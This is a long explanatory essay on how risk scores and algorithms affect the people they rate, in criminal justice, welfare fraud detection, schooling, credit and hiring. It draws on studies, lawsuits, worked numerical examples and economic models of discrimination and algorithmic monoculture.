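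Other evidence is mixed. Using a cut-off comparison in California, Tahamont (2019) found that the share of prisoners written up for breaking rules was about 11 percentage points higher in level II than in the stricter level III. Prisoners may behave worse in level II, or guards there may report more. In Pennsylvania, Caceres Bravo found no effect of security level on misconduct, but large differences between individual prisons. Prisoners sent to the worst tenth of prisons broke rules about twice as often as those sent to the best tenth, and were 11% more likely to return for a serious new crime. Overcrowding and the other prisoners' criminal histories helped predict which prisons were worst.

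Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study found the opposite for imprisonment itself. People whom judges imprisoned because they fell just on the wrong side of the cut-off reoffended less over the next seven years, partly because they spent some of that time behind bars. A harsh response to a risk label therefore doesn't always make the prediction come true. The California experiment is still the best evidence that it sometimes does, because treatment was assigned at random.

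### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 the Chicago police began using the Strategic Subjects List, a list of people at high risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for the research organisation RAND. The model predicted who would be *killed*. It counted how often the police had arrested someone together with a person who later became a homicide victim, and how often they had arrested someone together with a person who had been arrested with a later victim. Police staff reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list.

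Local commanders then received the names of these "persons of interest" with almost no instructions. Most told their officers to visit people at home or approach them on the street. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal programme of visits to warn people on the list about their risk, with a partner organisation that coordinated services for them. Nobody mentioned the list at more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed.

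Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Over the following year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They had more contact with the police and were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

The last figure is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched comparison group, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. This result was also the only statistically significant one among the five outcomes involving guns, which makes it more likely to be a fluke. The police had also chosen whom to list partly on information the researchers didn't have.

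If the effect is real, the most likely cause is that detectives had begun using the list to find suspects. The Chicago police told the researchers that officers looked through it after a shooting. Extra contact on the street did not explain the arrests, and nothing suggested that being on the list had driven people to violence. The list may have helped the police catch people who had shot someone, or it may have led them to arrest people they would otherwise have ignored. The study counted arrests, not convictions, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

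The change of purpose also made mistakes more harmful. Three of the 426 people were killed in the following year, a rate of 0.7%. That is 233 times the rate for an average resident, and might justify offering someone help, because a needless offer does little harm. It is a poor reason to suspect someone of murder, especially when the model had predicted only that he might be a victim. A later version of the list still did not separate likely victims from likely offenders, according to Upturn (2017), a research group, and the police said they would pay closer attention to anyone who scored 250 or more. Employers similarly repurpose credit scores when they use them in hiring.

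### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into severe debt, and the affair brought down the government in January 2021. A harsh rule did more of the damage than the algorithm that people often blame for it.

From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score how likely applications were to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority had a legitimate reason to hold that information, because a foreign parent's right to benefits depends on their residence status. Estimating who was likely to make mistakes was a new purpose, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator ruled that using the information this way was unlawful and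 discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials could not see what had raised a score, so they didn't know which part of an application to doubt.

The model selected people for checks but did not determine what happened to them afterward. The tax authority read the law as "all or nothing". Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, they lost the whole benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of its share might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

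Many of the victims were identified without the model, by a special anti-fraud team that investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. The team stopped their payments before establishing that any particular parent had done something wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families, but most victims waited years longer for redress.

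In principle, parents could correct the mistake by sending in documents, objecting to the decision, or going to court. But officials often didn't tell them which document was missing, and objections could take years. A court that accepted the all-or-nothing rule could agree that a parent had made only a small error and still make them repay everything. The authority kept a separate register of fraud suspicions covering about 270,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were on it and so couldn't dispute it.

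The rule would have ruined the families that the anti-fraud team investigated even if there had been no model. A wrongly flagged family would usually have faced only some paperwork and a delay if the rule had not existed. The model also did harm, because it made foreign parents more likely to face a check with such severe consequences.

### A label with no clear effect

In Wisconsin, by contrast, being labelled a high dropout risk led to no fixed treatment. The state scored middle-school pupils from 2012 to 2023 and recommended, but did not require, that schools look first at those in the high-risk group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools got no set instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

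Some former pupils thought the labels were harmful. Kennise Perry believed her own schools had probably seen her as high-risk. "You're already labeling them," she told The Markup, the news organisation that investigated the system. She credited her success to people who had given her a second chance.

Perdomo and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing pupils just either side of the cut-offs between risk categories, using nearly a decade of records. Pupils who just fell into a higher-risk category were about 5% more likely to graduate on time than nearly identical pupils who just missed it. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have helped a little or done nothing. The result was no clearer in schools that used the system regularly.

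This is evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect, at least for pupils near a cut-off. Small effects could have cancelled out if some schools gave extra help to pupils marked red and others gave up on them. About a third of schools also did not log in regularly, so their staff may rarely have seen the labels, which would have limited any effect.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools needed individual scores. Facts about a pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and average income, predicted dropout almost as well as the full model. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that giving extra help to everyone in the schools with the worst prospects would have raised graduation rates at least as much as targeting pupils one by one. This approach would miss some struggling pupils in successful schools, but schools would not need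 lists that flag individual pupils.

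## How credit scores came to shape the lives they measure

A lender acts on every credit score it checks, whereas Wisconsin's schools could ignore a pupil's dropout score. The lender either refuses the loan or grants it at a price that depends on the score and records whether the borrower repays. Lenders have used scores this way on most American adults for decades, so the evidence on how scores affect people is unusually good.

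### From reputation to points

American businessmen set up the first consumer credit bureaus on the East Coast in the late nineteenth century, according to Kiviat (2019). The early New York bureaus published rating books that looked like city directories. The books listed each person's name, address and occupation, with a letter code for their reputation, according to the University of New Hampshire's *A history of credit bureaus in America* (2017). The bureaus kept the key to the codes separately.

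A store's credit manager also interviewed applicants in person. The historian Josh Lauer, interviewed by Webb-Orenstein (2017) in *Democratizing Credit*, says that managers relied on experience, intuition and a supposed sixth sense for character, which left plenty of room for prejudice. They resisted statistics at first because they thought creditworthiness depended on whether someone was willing to pay, and calculating it sounded to them like working out gambling odds.

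Bill Fair and Earl Isaac developed the first commercial scoring system in 1958, for a finance company in St. Louis. They compared old loans that customers had repaid with loans they hadn't, and gave each answer on the application form points based on how well it separated the two groups. A clerk added up the points, and the company refused anyone below a cut-off. The early scorecards were sheets of cardboard, as Poon (2007) notes in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*.

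Lauer writes in *Financial History* (2017) that a handful of computerised bureaus bought out hundreds of local ones in the 1970s and 1980s. Early computers had little memory, so the bureaus had to use fewer categories of information. They then began to calculate scores from their own files, which lenders anywhere in the country could buy for people they had never met.

### From refusing a loan to pricing it

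*Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring*, a report from the PricewaterhouseCoopers Endowment for The Business of Government, describes lenders using scores to decide whether to lend "and, increasingly, on what terms". In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that dominated the market for packaged mortgages, built Fair and Isaac's FICO score into their automated systems. Poon (2009), in *From new deal institutions to capital markets*, argues that this split mortgage lending in two. Cautious lenders made "prime" loans that met the two companies' standards, while a "subprime" market took on more risk for investors who wanted higher returns. Lenders could now offer expensive loans to people they would once have refused because of a low score.

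Some arithmetic shows why lenders wanted to set prices this way. Suppose a lender pays 5% a year for the money it lends and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. On a one-year loan, it breaks even when:

(1 − chance of default) × (1 + interest rate) = 1.05

| Chance of default | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 31.3% |

If half the applicants had a 2% risk of default and half had a 20% risk, a lender that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge everyone 18% interest. The safe borrowers would pay more than twice what their risk justified, and many would not borrow. That would leave the lender with mostly risky customers, and it would have to raise the rate again.

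The formula treats each borrower's risk as fixed. If a higher interest rate makes default more likely, the lender is charging partly for risk that the higher rate creates.

### The same loan at two prices

Suppose Ana borrows $10,000 and repays it in equal monthly instalments over three years. She takes home $2,500 a month, spends $1,900 on essentials such as rent and food, and has no savings. A lender that thinks she is safe charges her 8% a year, and one that thinks she is risky charges 24%.

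| | 8% a year | 24% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $313 | $392 |
| Total interest | $1,281 | $4,124 |
| Money left each month | $287 | $208 |
| Largest fall in income she can absorb | 11.5% | 8.3% |

If her employer cuts her hours and her pay falls by 10%, or $250 a month, she can still make the payment on the cheaper loan and have $37 left, but she would be $42 short with the more expensive one.

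Suppose 1,000 people are in exactly Ana's position. During the loan, 100 of them lose more than $287 a month, and another 40 lose between $208 and $287. At 8% interest, 100 people miss a payment, and at 24%, 140 do. If a lender used scores no better than guesses to charge half of these people 8% and the other half 24%, it would find that its "risky" borrowers did miss payments more often.

The prediction comes only partly true. If the lender had estimated the borrowers' risk at 20%, retraining would lower that estimate, perhaps to a stable point still above 10%.

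People may also respond in ways the example leaves out. They might borrow less at 24%. Or they might pay the expensive loan first and delay paying a cheaper debt or a utility bill, a possibility Karlan and Zinman (2007) raise in an early version of *Observing Unobservables*. In that case, a higher rate could even reduce missed payments on the expensive loan.

### An experiment with three interest rates

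People who pay high interest default more often than people who pay low interest. The interest may cause the defaults, or expensive loans may attract riskier borrowers, because people who doubt they will repay have less reason to care about the rate. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separates the two explanations with an experiment at a South African lender that typically charged 200% annual interest.

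In 2003 the company wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records, offering each a loan at a randomly chosen interest rate. It lent to 4,348 of them. After a loan officer approved a customer's application, a computer revealed the rate the customer would actually pay, which for 41% of customers was lower than the rate in the letter. Once all the other terms were final, the company told a randomly chosen 47% that they could have the same rate on any loan in the next year if they kept up their payments.

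Karlan and Zinman tested whether high interest rates attract risky borrowers by comparing customers who had accepted offers at different rates but ended up paying the same rate. They then tested whether high rates cause default by comparing customers who had accepted offers at the same rate but ended up paying different rates.

They found no clear evidence that expensive offers attracted riskier people. People who had accepted an offer at a higher rate defaulted somewhat more, but the difference could have been due to chance. The rate customers actually paid had only a weak effect. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the time customers spent behind on their payments, one of three measures of default, by about 3%, and even this result was only marginally significant.

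This result weakens the case that high interest causes many defaults, but the loans were small and short. A typical customer borrowed 1,000 rand (about $150), usually for four months. At the company's highest normal rate, the monthly payment would have been about 370 rand, and a cut of one percentage point would have saved 10 rand a month, or roughly 0.3% of the typical customer's income. Ana's more expensive loan costs her an extra 3% of her income every month for three years. The experiment therefore can't rule out a substantial effect for larger loans. It also included only customers who had repaid this company before.

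The promise of cheap future loans had a much larger effect, reducing default by 13 to 21% depending on the measure. It didn't change what anyone owed on the current loan, so it must have worked by giving people a reason to repay. A low credit score may weaken that reason, because someone who expects lenders to refuse or overcharge them whatever they do gains less from making a difficult payment on time. This is an inference, since the company added a reward for some customers and never took one away.

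### Thin files

A person who has had few loans, or only recent ones, has what lenders call a thin file. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million people to study how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell seriously behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

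The credit score was 7% less accurate for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for people in the lowest quarter of incomes than for those with higher incomes, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5. Blattner and Nelson call these groups' scores noisier. A noisy score can be too high or too low, so it might seem to help as many people as it hurts.

A thin credit file can keep a low-risk applicant from getting a loan without helping a high-risk applicant get one. Suppose two groups of applicants both have an average default risk of 12%, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 10%. One applicant has a true risk of 6%, and her file suggests 6%. If files in her group are reliable, the lender might give her file 80% of the weight and the group average 20%. Her estimated risk is then 7.2%, and she gets the loan. If files in her group are thin, the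 lender might give her file only 30% of the weight. Her estimated risk is then 10.2%, and the lender refuses her. For an applicant with a true risk of 15%, a thin file lowers the estimate from 14.4% to 12.9%, but the lender refuses him either way.

Better statistics did little to close the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models, including machine-learning models that used 219 facts about each person's credit history. They also tried training a separate model for each group and giving the smaller groups more weight. About half of the gap came from credit files that showed too few loans, too short a history, too little variety, or past defaults. The rest may reflect differences in which missed payments get reported, or some people's misfortunes being harder to foresee.

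In one model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional loans to minority applicants would go to people lenders should have approved by their own commercial standards.

A refusal also keeps the applicant's credit file thin. She can't build up a year of payments on a loan she didn't get, so the next lender sees much the same file and may refuse her too, even though she never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the term for an effect that outlasts its cause. Ana's high interest rate could make a false prediction come true, whereas a refusal only prevents anyone from finding out that it was false. Blattner and Nelson infer this loop from their results and did not follow refused applicants to see how long it lasts.

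### When employers read credit records

Landlords, insurers, phone companies and many employers also check credit records. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label use", as when a doctor prescribes a drug for a condition it wasn't approved to treat. American employers can't see a person's credit score, but they can buy a version of the credit report. In one survey, 47% of firms said they checked job candidates' credit information.

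Credit bureaus delete old defaults and bankruptcies from credit reports on a fixed date, set by law or by their own rules. Researchers can therefore measure how such a record affects people, because the deletion changes nothing about a person except the label.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) found that an extra year with a bad credit record lowered employment among Swedish pawnshop borrowers by 3 percentage points and earnings by about $1,000. Many of these borrowers had only a weak foothold in the job market. Until October 2003, Swedish registries deleted each default on 31 December of the third year after it was recorded. After that, they deleted it exactly three years after it was recorded. Someone who defaulted in February 2001 therefore carried the record for eight months less than someone who defaulted in February 2000, while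 the change made little difference for people who defaulted near the end of the year. Bos and colleagues compared these groups to account for other changes in the Swedish economy.

A bad credit record might keep someone out of work because employers see it, or because the person can't borrow to buy a car for commuting. The 2016 version of the paper by Bos and colleagues gives two reasons to think that employers were responsible. First, deleting the record had no detectable effect on a spouse's income, though a shortage of credit should affect the whole household. Second, Swedish employers see only whether someone has any defaults, while banks see how many. After deletion, people with many defaults gained credit and people with few did not, but both groups were about equally likely to gain work, apparently because employers had been treating them alike.

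American results are very different. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, studied people who had gone bankrupt. Credit bureaus delete one type of bankruptcy from credit reports after seven years and another after ten, so the researchers could compare the two groups around the seventh year. Three years after the deletion, people's credit card limits had risen by $1,328, from an average of $2,784, but their chance of having a job had hardly changed. With data on 3.5 million people, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. They also found no effect on jobs from laws in 11 states restricting employers' credit checks.

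Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference to how common financial trouble is in each country. In a 2007 survey, 20.8% of American households were late on a debt payment. In a Swedish survey a year later, which asked a different question, only 0.7% were behind on a loan other than a mortgage. An American employer who rejected everyone with a blemished record would lose a large share of applicants, while a Swedish employer might see the same blemish as a sign of something unusual about the applicant.

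The records also differed. The Swedish ones were about three years old and could concern any unpaid debt, while the American ones were seven-year-old bankruptcies, which an employer might consider too old to matter. Dobbie and colleagues warn against assuming that a recent default would be equally harmless. People in the Swedish sample also had much weaker ties to the job market, so one more reason to reject them may matter more.

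American employers who overlooked an old bankruptcy weren't making a mistake. Dobbie and colleagues studied people whose bankruptcy had recently disappeared from their credit file. Among people in the same industry and pay band, the hidden bankruptcy barely predicted who would still be employed three years later.

### What scoring replaced

The deleted bankruptcies did predict who would fall behind on a loan. Among people with similar earlier scores, those with a deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card over the next three years than those who had never gone bankrupt, whose rate was 19.3%. Years of expensive credit may have caused some of that difference, but lenders had good reason to want the information. When a bureau deletes it, other borrowers may pay slightly more for credit.

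Supporters of scoring also argue that it helps people whom credit managers used to turn away. A manager who distrusted an applicant's accent or skin colour could refuse her on instinct, and she had no way to prove him wrong. With a score, every bill she has paid counts in her favour. American law forbids lenders to use race in a scoring model, and an auditor can check whether a model includes it, which was impossible with a manager's instinct. Dobbie and colleagues note supporters' claim that the growing use of credit reports has expanded lending to minority communities that lenders had historically shut out.

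Lauer, who is critical of the industry, agrees that scoring is fairer in this respect, but he thinks borrowers lost the chance to explain missed payments. An applicant could tell a credit manager that they had fallen behind because of an illness or an accident, whereas a score reflects only the missed payments. Lauer also finds that the old moral judgement has survived among the public. Many people with low scores feel ashamed of them, even if they fell behind because they lost a job.

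Pricing can also be better for a borrower than a cut-off. If Ana needs the $10,000 to replace the car that gets her to work, paying $4,124 in interest may be better than losing her job. If she makes every payment, she also builds a repayment record, which a refused applicant can't do. The harm from an expensive loan therefore depends on whether the borrower would otherwise have had a cheaper loan or none.

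Blattner and Nelson's findings support neither abolishing scores nor leaving them alone. The applicants whom lenders wrongly refused needed a more informative file.

### Machine learning and hidden scores

Lenders are increasingly replacing the old scorecard with machine-learning models, which can detect complicated patterns in hundreds of facts. Blattner and Nelson found that these models may predict default better overall but still do little for people with thin files. They cite Fuster and colleagues, who warn that more flexible models could reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. A model that better detects signs of risk will find more of them among people who have had more financial trouble, even if it applies the same rule to everyone.

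Similar models now score job applicants, and an American court has to decide whether the law on credit reports covers these scores. Congress passed that law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in 1970, when bureaus still collected gossip about people's private lives, so it covers reports on a person's character and general reputation as well as their debts. An employer needs the applicant's permission to buy such a report and must show them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute mistakes.

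In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. The company's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the "Match Score" Eightfold gives each candidate is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains. They say the company collected their data without the required disclosures or consent. The software also attaches labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human reads the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

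Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it isn't a credit bureau because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants themselves provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Much may depend on where the data came from. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold scraped social media profiles and other online sources, which would make it look more like the old bureaus. If the software read only the application, it would look more like a tool for sorting CVs. The question was still unresolved in October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Europe's highest court had already ruled on a related question about credit scores in a case involving the German bureau SCHUFA.

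If the plaintiffs won, applicants could find out that a score existed and correct the facts behind it. An applicant could use a letter to show that she held a job until 2024, but no document would prove that she is a team player.

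## How separate effects add up to lasting rank

If one employer's software wrongly rates an applicant as a poor team player, she misses out on that job but can apply to another employer. She acquires a place in a hierarchy only if other institutions make the same mistake about her and the mistake lasts. If such mistakes mainly affect people from one group, the group acquires a rank too. Once everybody knows the ranking, it can start to look like a fact about the people in it.

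### Ten employers, one mistake

Suppose that 1 million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. That makes 2 million wrong rejections, or two per person on average. If the employers err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 million, so probably nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten use one model, they reject the same 200,000 people. If five employers use one model and five use another that errs independently, all ten reject the same 40,000 people. In all three cases, an auditor checking any one employer would find an error rate of 20%.

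Real employers fall in between. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants play online games that are supposed to measure traits such as trust and appetite for risk. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish current staff chosen by the employer from random people in its database. The company keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor session can count against the applicant each time they apply in that period.

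The models advised against 42% of applications on average. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got a negative recommendation every time. About 3% would have if each application had independently had a 42% chance of a negative recommendation. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got only negative recommendations, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each job's own rejection rate, and also found that more people were rejected for every job they applied for than would be expected by chance.

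They then looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to centralised scoring. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to favour or reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and separate human recruiters would agree about some of them too. The pymetrics records contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so the 4% includes an unknown number of people whom every employer was right to turn down.

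When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for only some jobs. In a simulation based on the jobs similar applicants had applied for, a person needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Buying models from different companies may not make their mistakes independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of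 their errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) comes closer to isolating errors. The researchers had ten language models choose between two invented applicants, and changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the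 time. If each model were equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, the exclusion rate would be about 1%. Post-training raised it from 5.6% to 17.3%.

Most of the rise came from growing agreement about things other than race, gender and age, probably skills and degree subjects, which is what an employer would want. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones with otherwise identical profiles, so the gap reflects a shared bias rather than merit. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, and employers may use stronger ones in quite different ways.

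### Would as many people lose out anyway?

The example of the ten employers leaves out the number of jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival moves down its list, so the runner-up at one firm gets a job at another.

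A shared model can even help some applicants. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, people who got jobs were more likely to get the ones they wanted if all the firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. The larger increase under random ranking would favour people with the time and money to apply everywhere.

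However, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can make worse choices as a group by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. Two firms using separate, slightly less accurate methods assess the candidates independently.

The argument from a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring but harder to apply to loans or bail. A bank that wrongly refuses one borrower doesn't have to lend to another, and a judge who jails one defendant doesn't have to release someone else. In those settings, shared errors can increase the number of people who lose out everywhere.

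Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people are left without one every year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared model makes this more likely. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its top choice, and B is left without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still left without a job. If the firms shared one model, they would hire its top two candidates, so a change in who ranked last would always change who was left out. Hedden and Raghavan add that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance at work. But a person nobody hired has no recent work performance to show, much as a refused borrower's credit file stays thin.

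### How an early verdict lasts

The objection to shared models that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that institutions may stop learning about people they have passed over. They simulated a series of decision-makers choosing between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever had the better record so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, decision-makers who all saw the same record could abandon it for good. When they were split into groups that kept separate records, some group was more likely to keep trying it, so shared records led to the wrong conclusion more often.

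Whether a small initial preference lasts also depends on the kind of work. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm very slightly prefers one of two almost identical workers. In scientific research, most news about a worker is good, such as a published paper. If the favourite has no early success, the firm soon rates the favourite below the other worker, who then gets a chance, so the initial preference hardly matters.

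Most news about an airline pilot's performance is bad news. If a firm favours one of two pilots, each uneventful flight improves its opinion of that pilot, so the other never flies unless something goes wrong. The two may end up with completely different careers, although the firm has learned nothing about the second. The firm has no reason to be dissatisfied, since the pilot it chose is doing well. Many of the outcomes that institutions score people on, such as default, reoffending and dropping out, resemble this case.

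### Two identical groups

This explains how an individual can get stuck, but not why the people at the bottom so often belong to the same group. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that employers' beliefs could be enough to create unequal outcomes between two groups with the same abilities. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training before meeting an employer. The employer can't observe the training, but sees the worker's group and an imperfect signal of training, such as a test result.

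In a numerical example of the model, a job is worth 10 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in both groups. An employer gains 2 by hiring a trained worker and loses 1 by hiring an untrained one, so it hires anyone whose chance of being trained is at least one in three. The employer estimates that chance from the worker's test result and its belief about what share of the worker's group has trained.

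| Test result | Share of trained workers | Share of untrained workers | Chance of being trained, if the employer believes 40% of the group are | Chance of being trained, if the employer believes 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 12% | 5% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| High | 30% | 10% | 67% | 43% |

If employers believe that 40% of a group are trained, they hire people with middle and high results. Training then raises a worker's chance of a job from 50% to 90%. If a job is worth 10, that increase is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the 40% of the group who can train for less than 4 do so.

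If employers believe that 20% of a group are trained, they hire only people with high results. Training then raises the chance of a job from 10% to 30%, a gain worth 2, and 20% of the group train. Employers' beliefs about both groups are correct. They hire 66% of the first group and 14% of the second, although the groups had the same abilities and costs.

A small difference in employers' starting beliefs can lead to a much larger difference in training. Employers hire people with middle results only if they believe that at least 25% of the group are trained. If they start out believing that 26% of one group and 24% of the other are trained, 40% of the first group and 20% of the second end up trained.

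Nobody gains from the gap in this model. Employers make an average profit of 0.42 on each applicant from the first group and 0.04 on each from the second, so they would be better off if both groups trained at the higher rate. But no employer can change this alone. Suppose one employer in a hundred began hiring people with middle results from the second group. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so the value of training would rise only from 2 to 2.02, and those employers would lose an average of 0.18 on each extra person they hired. Onuchic notes that in later models, where the groups' wages affect each other, the favoured group can benefit from the other's disadvantage. The favoured group would then have a reason to resist change.

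A law requiring employers to hire from both groups at the same rate might break the pattern. With these numbers it would make the groups equal, though possibly both at the lower rate. With other numbers, Coate and Loury found that employers might lower their hiring standard for the second group so far that its members no longer needed training to get the job. Employers would then still believe, correctly, that fewer people in that group were trained. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested both possibilities in a laboratory. They easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but behaviour differed from what was predicted for the bad one.

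The model shows that a ranking between groups can arise without any difference in ability, but it doesn't show that any actual ranking arose this way. It also can't explain why employers think less of one group than another, which depends on history. A computer model trained on these employers' records would rate the groups the same way the employers do, and its scores would be calibrated.

Group differences can also disappear in an average. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. This is above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, they found that about 11% of the jobs with enough data fell below that threshold for Black applicants, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those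 jobs.

### When a rank looks deserved

Suppose two workers could each train at a cost of 3. Training is worth 4 to the worker from the first group, so she trains. It is worth only 2 to the worker from the second group, so he doesn't. Anyone who compared them later would see that only she had made an effort and might conclude that she deserved the job, even though he would have trained too if it had been worth as much to him.

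The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy describe a whole society that works this way in their 2024 book *The Ordinal Society*. Organisations now record so much of what people do that they can rank almost everyone as better or worse customers, borrowers or workers, and treat them accordingly. If a lender refuses someone because of her race, she can object that the lender never looked at her as an individual. A score seems to be an individual assessment because it draws on her own payments, purchases and exam results, so her rank, high or low, seems to be what her conduct deserves.

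Fourcade and Healy's interpretation covers many developments at once, and no single experiment could confirm it. But it fits some evidence, such as the shame many people feel about low credit scores. It may also explain how a ranking can survive criticism. People who think a score is unfair usually ask for a more accurate one, which leaves the ranking in place and makes it more credible.

A score can also make the effects of mistreatment look like a trait of the person mistreated. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, it gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. Those estimates might have been accurate, since employers do discriminate, but the service scored the job seekers, not the employers. If people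 come to expect less of everyone with a low score, having one also becomes a social role.

### Personality from a photograph

Software designed to infer personality from faces is a good test of these ideas. In a 2025 working paper, Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan and colleagues applied such software to the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates. It estimated the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These "Photo Big Five" scores predicted the rank of a graduate's business school and their pay, seniority and promotion. The scores were about as informative as race, attractiveness or educational background, and only weakly related to test scores.

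The software learned from people who had supplied both photographs and answers to a personality questionnaire. In a 2020 study of the method, Alexander Kachur and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24 between the software's predictions and the questionnaire scores. At that level, the software would pick the more conscientious of two random people about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

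Genes and hormones might influence both face and personality, as supporters of the method suggest, but a photograph also shows whether someone smiled, dressed well and paid a good photographer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites an investigation in which video-interview software gave applicants different personality scores depending on their glasses and background.

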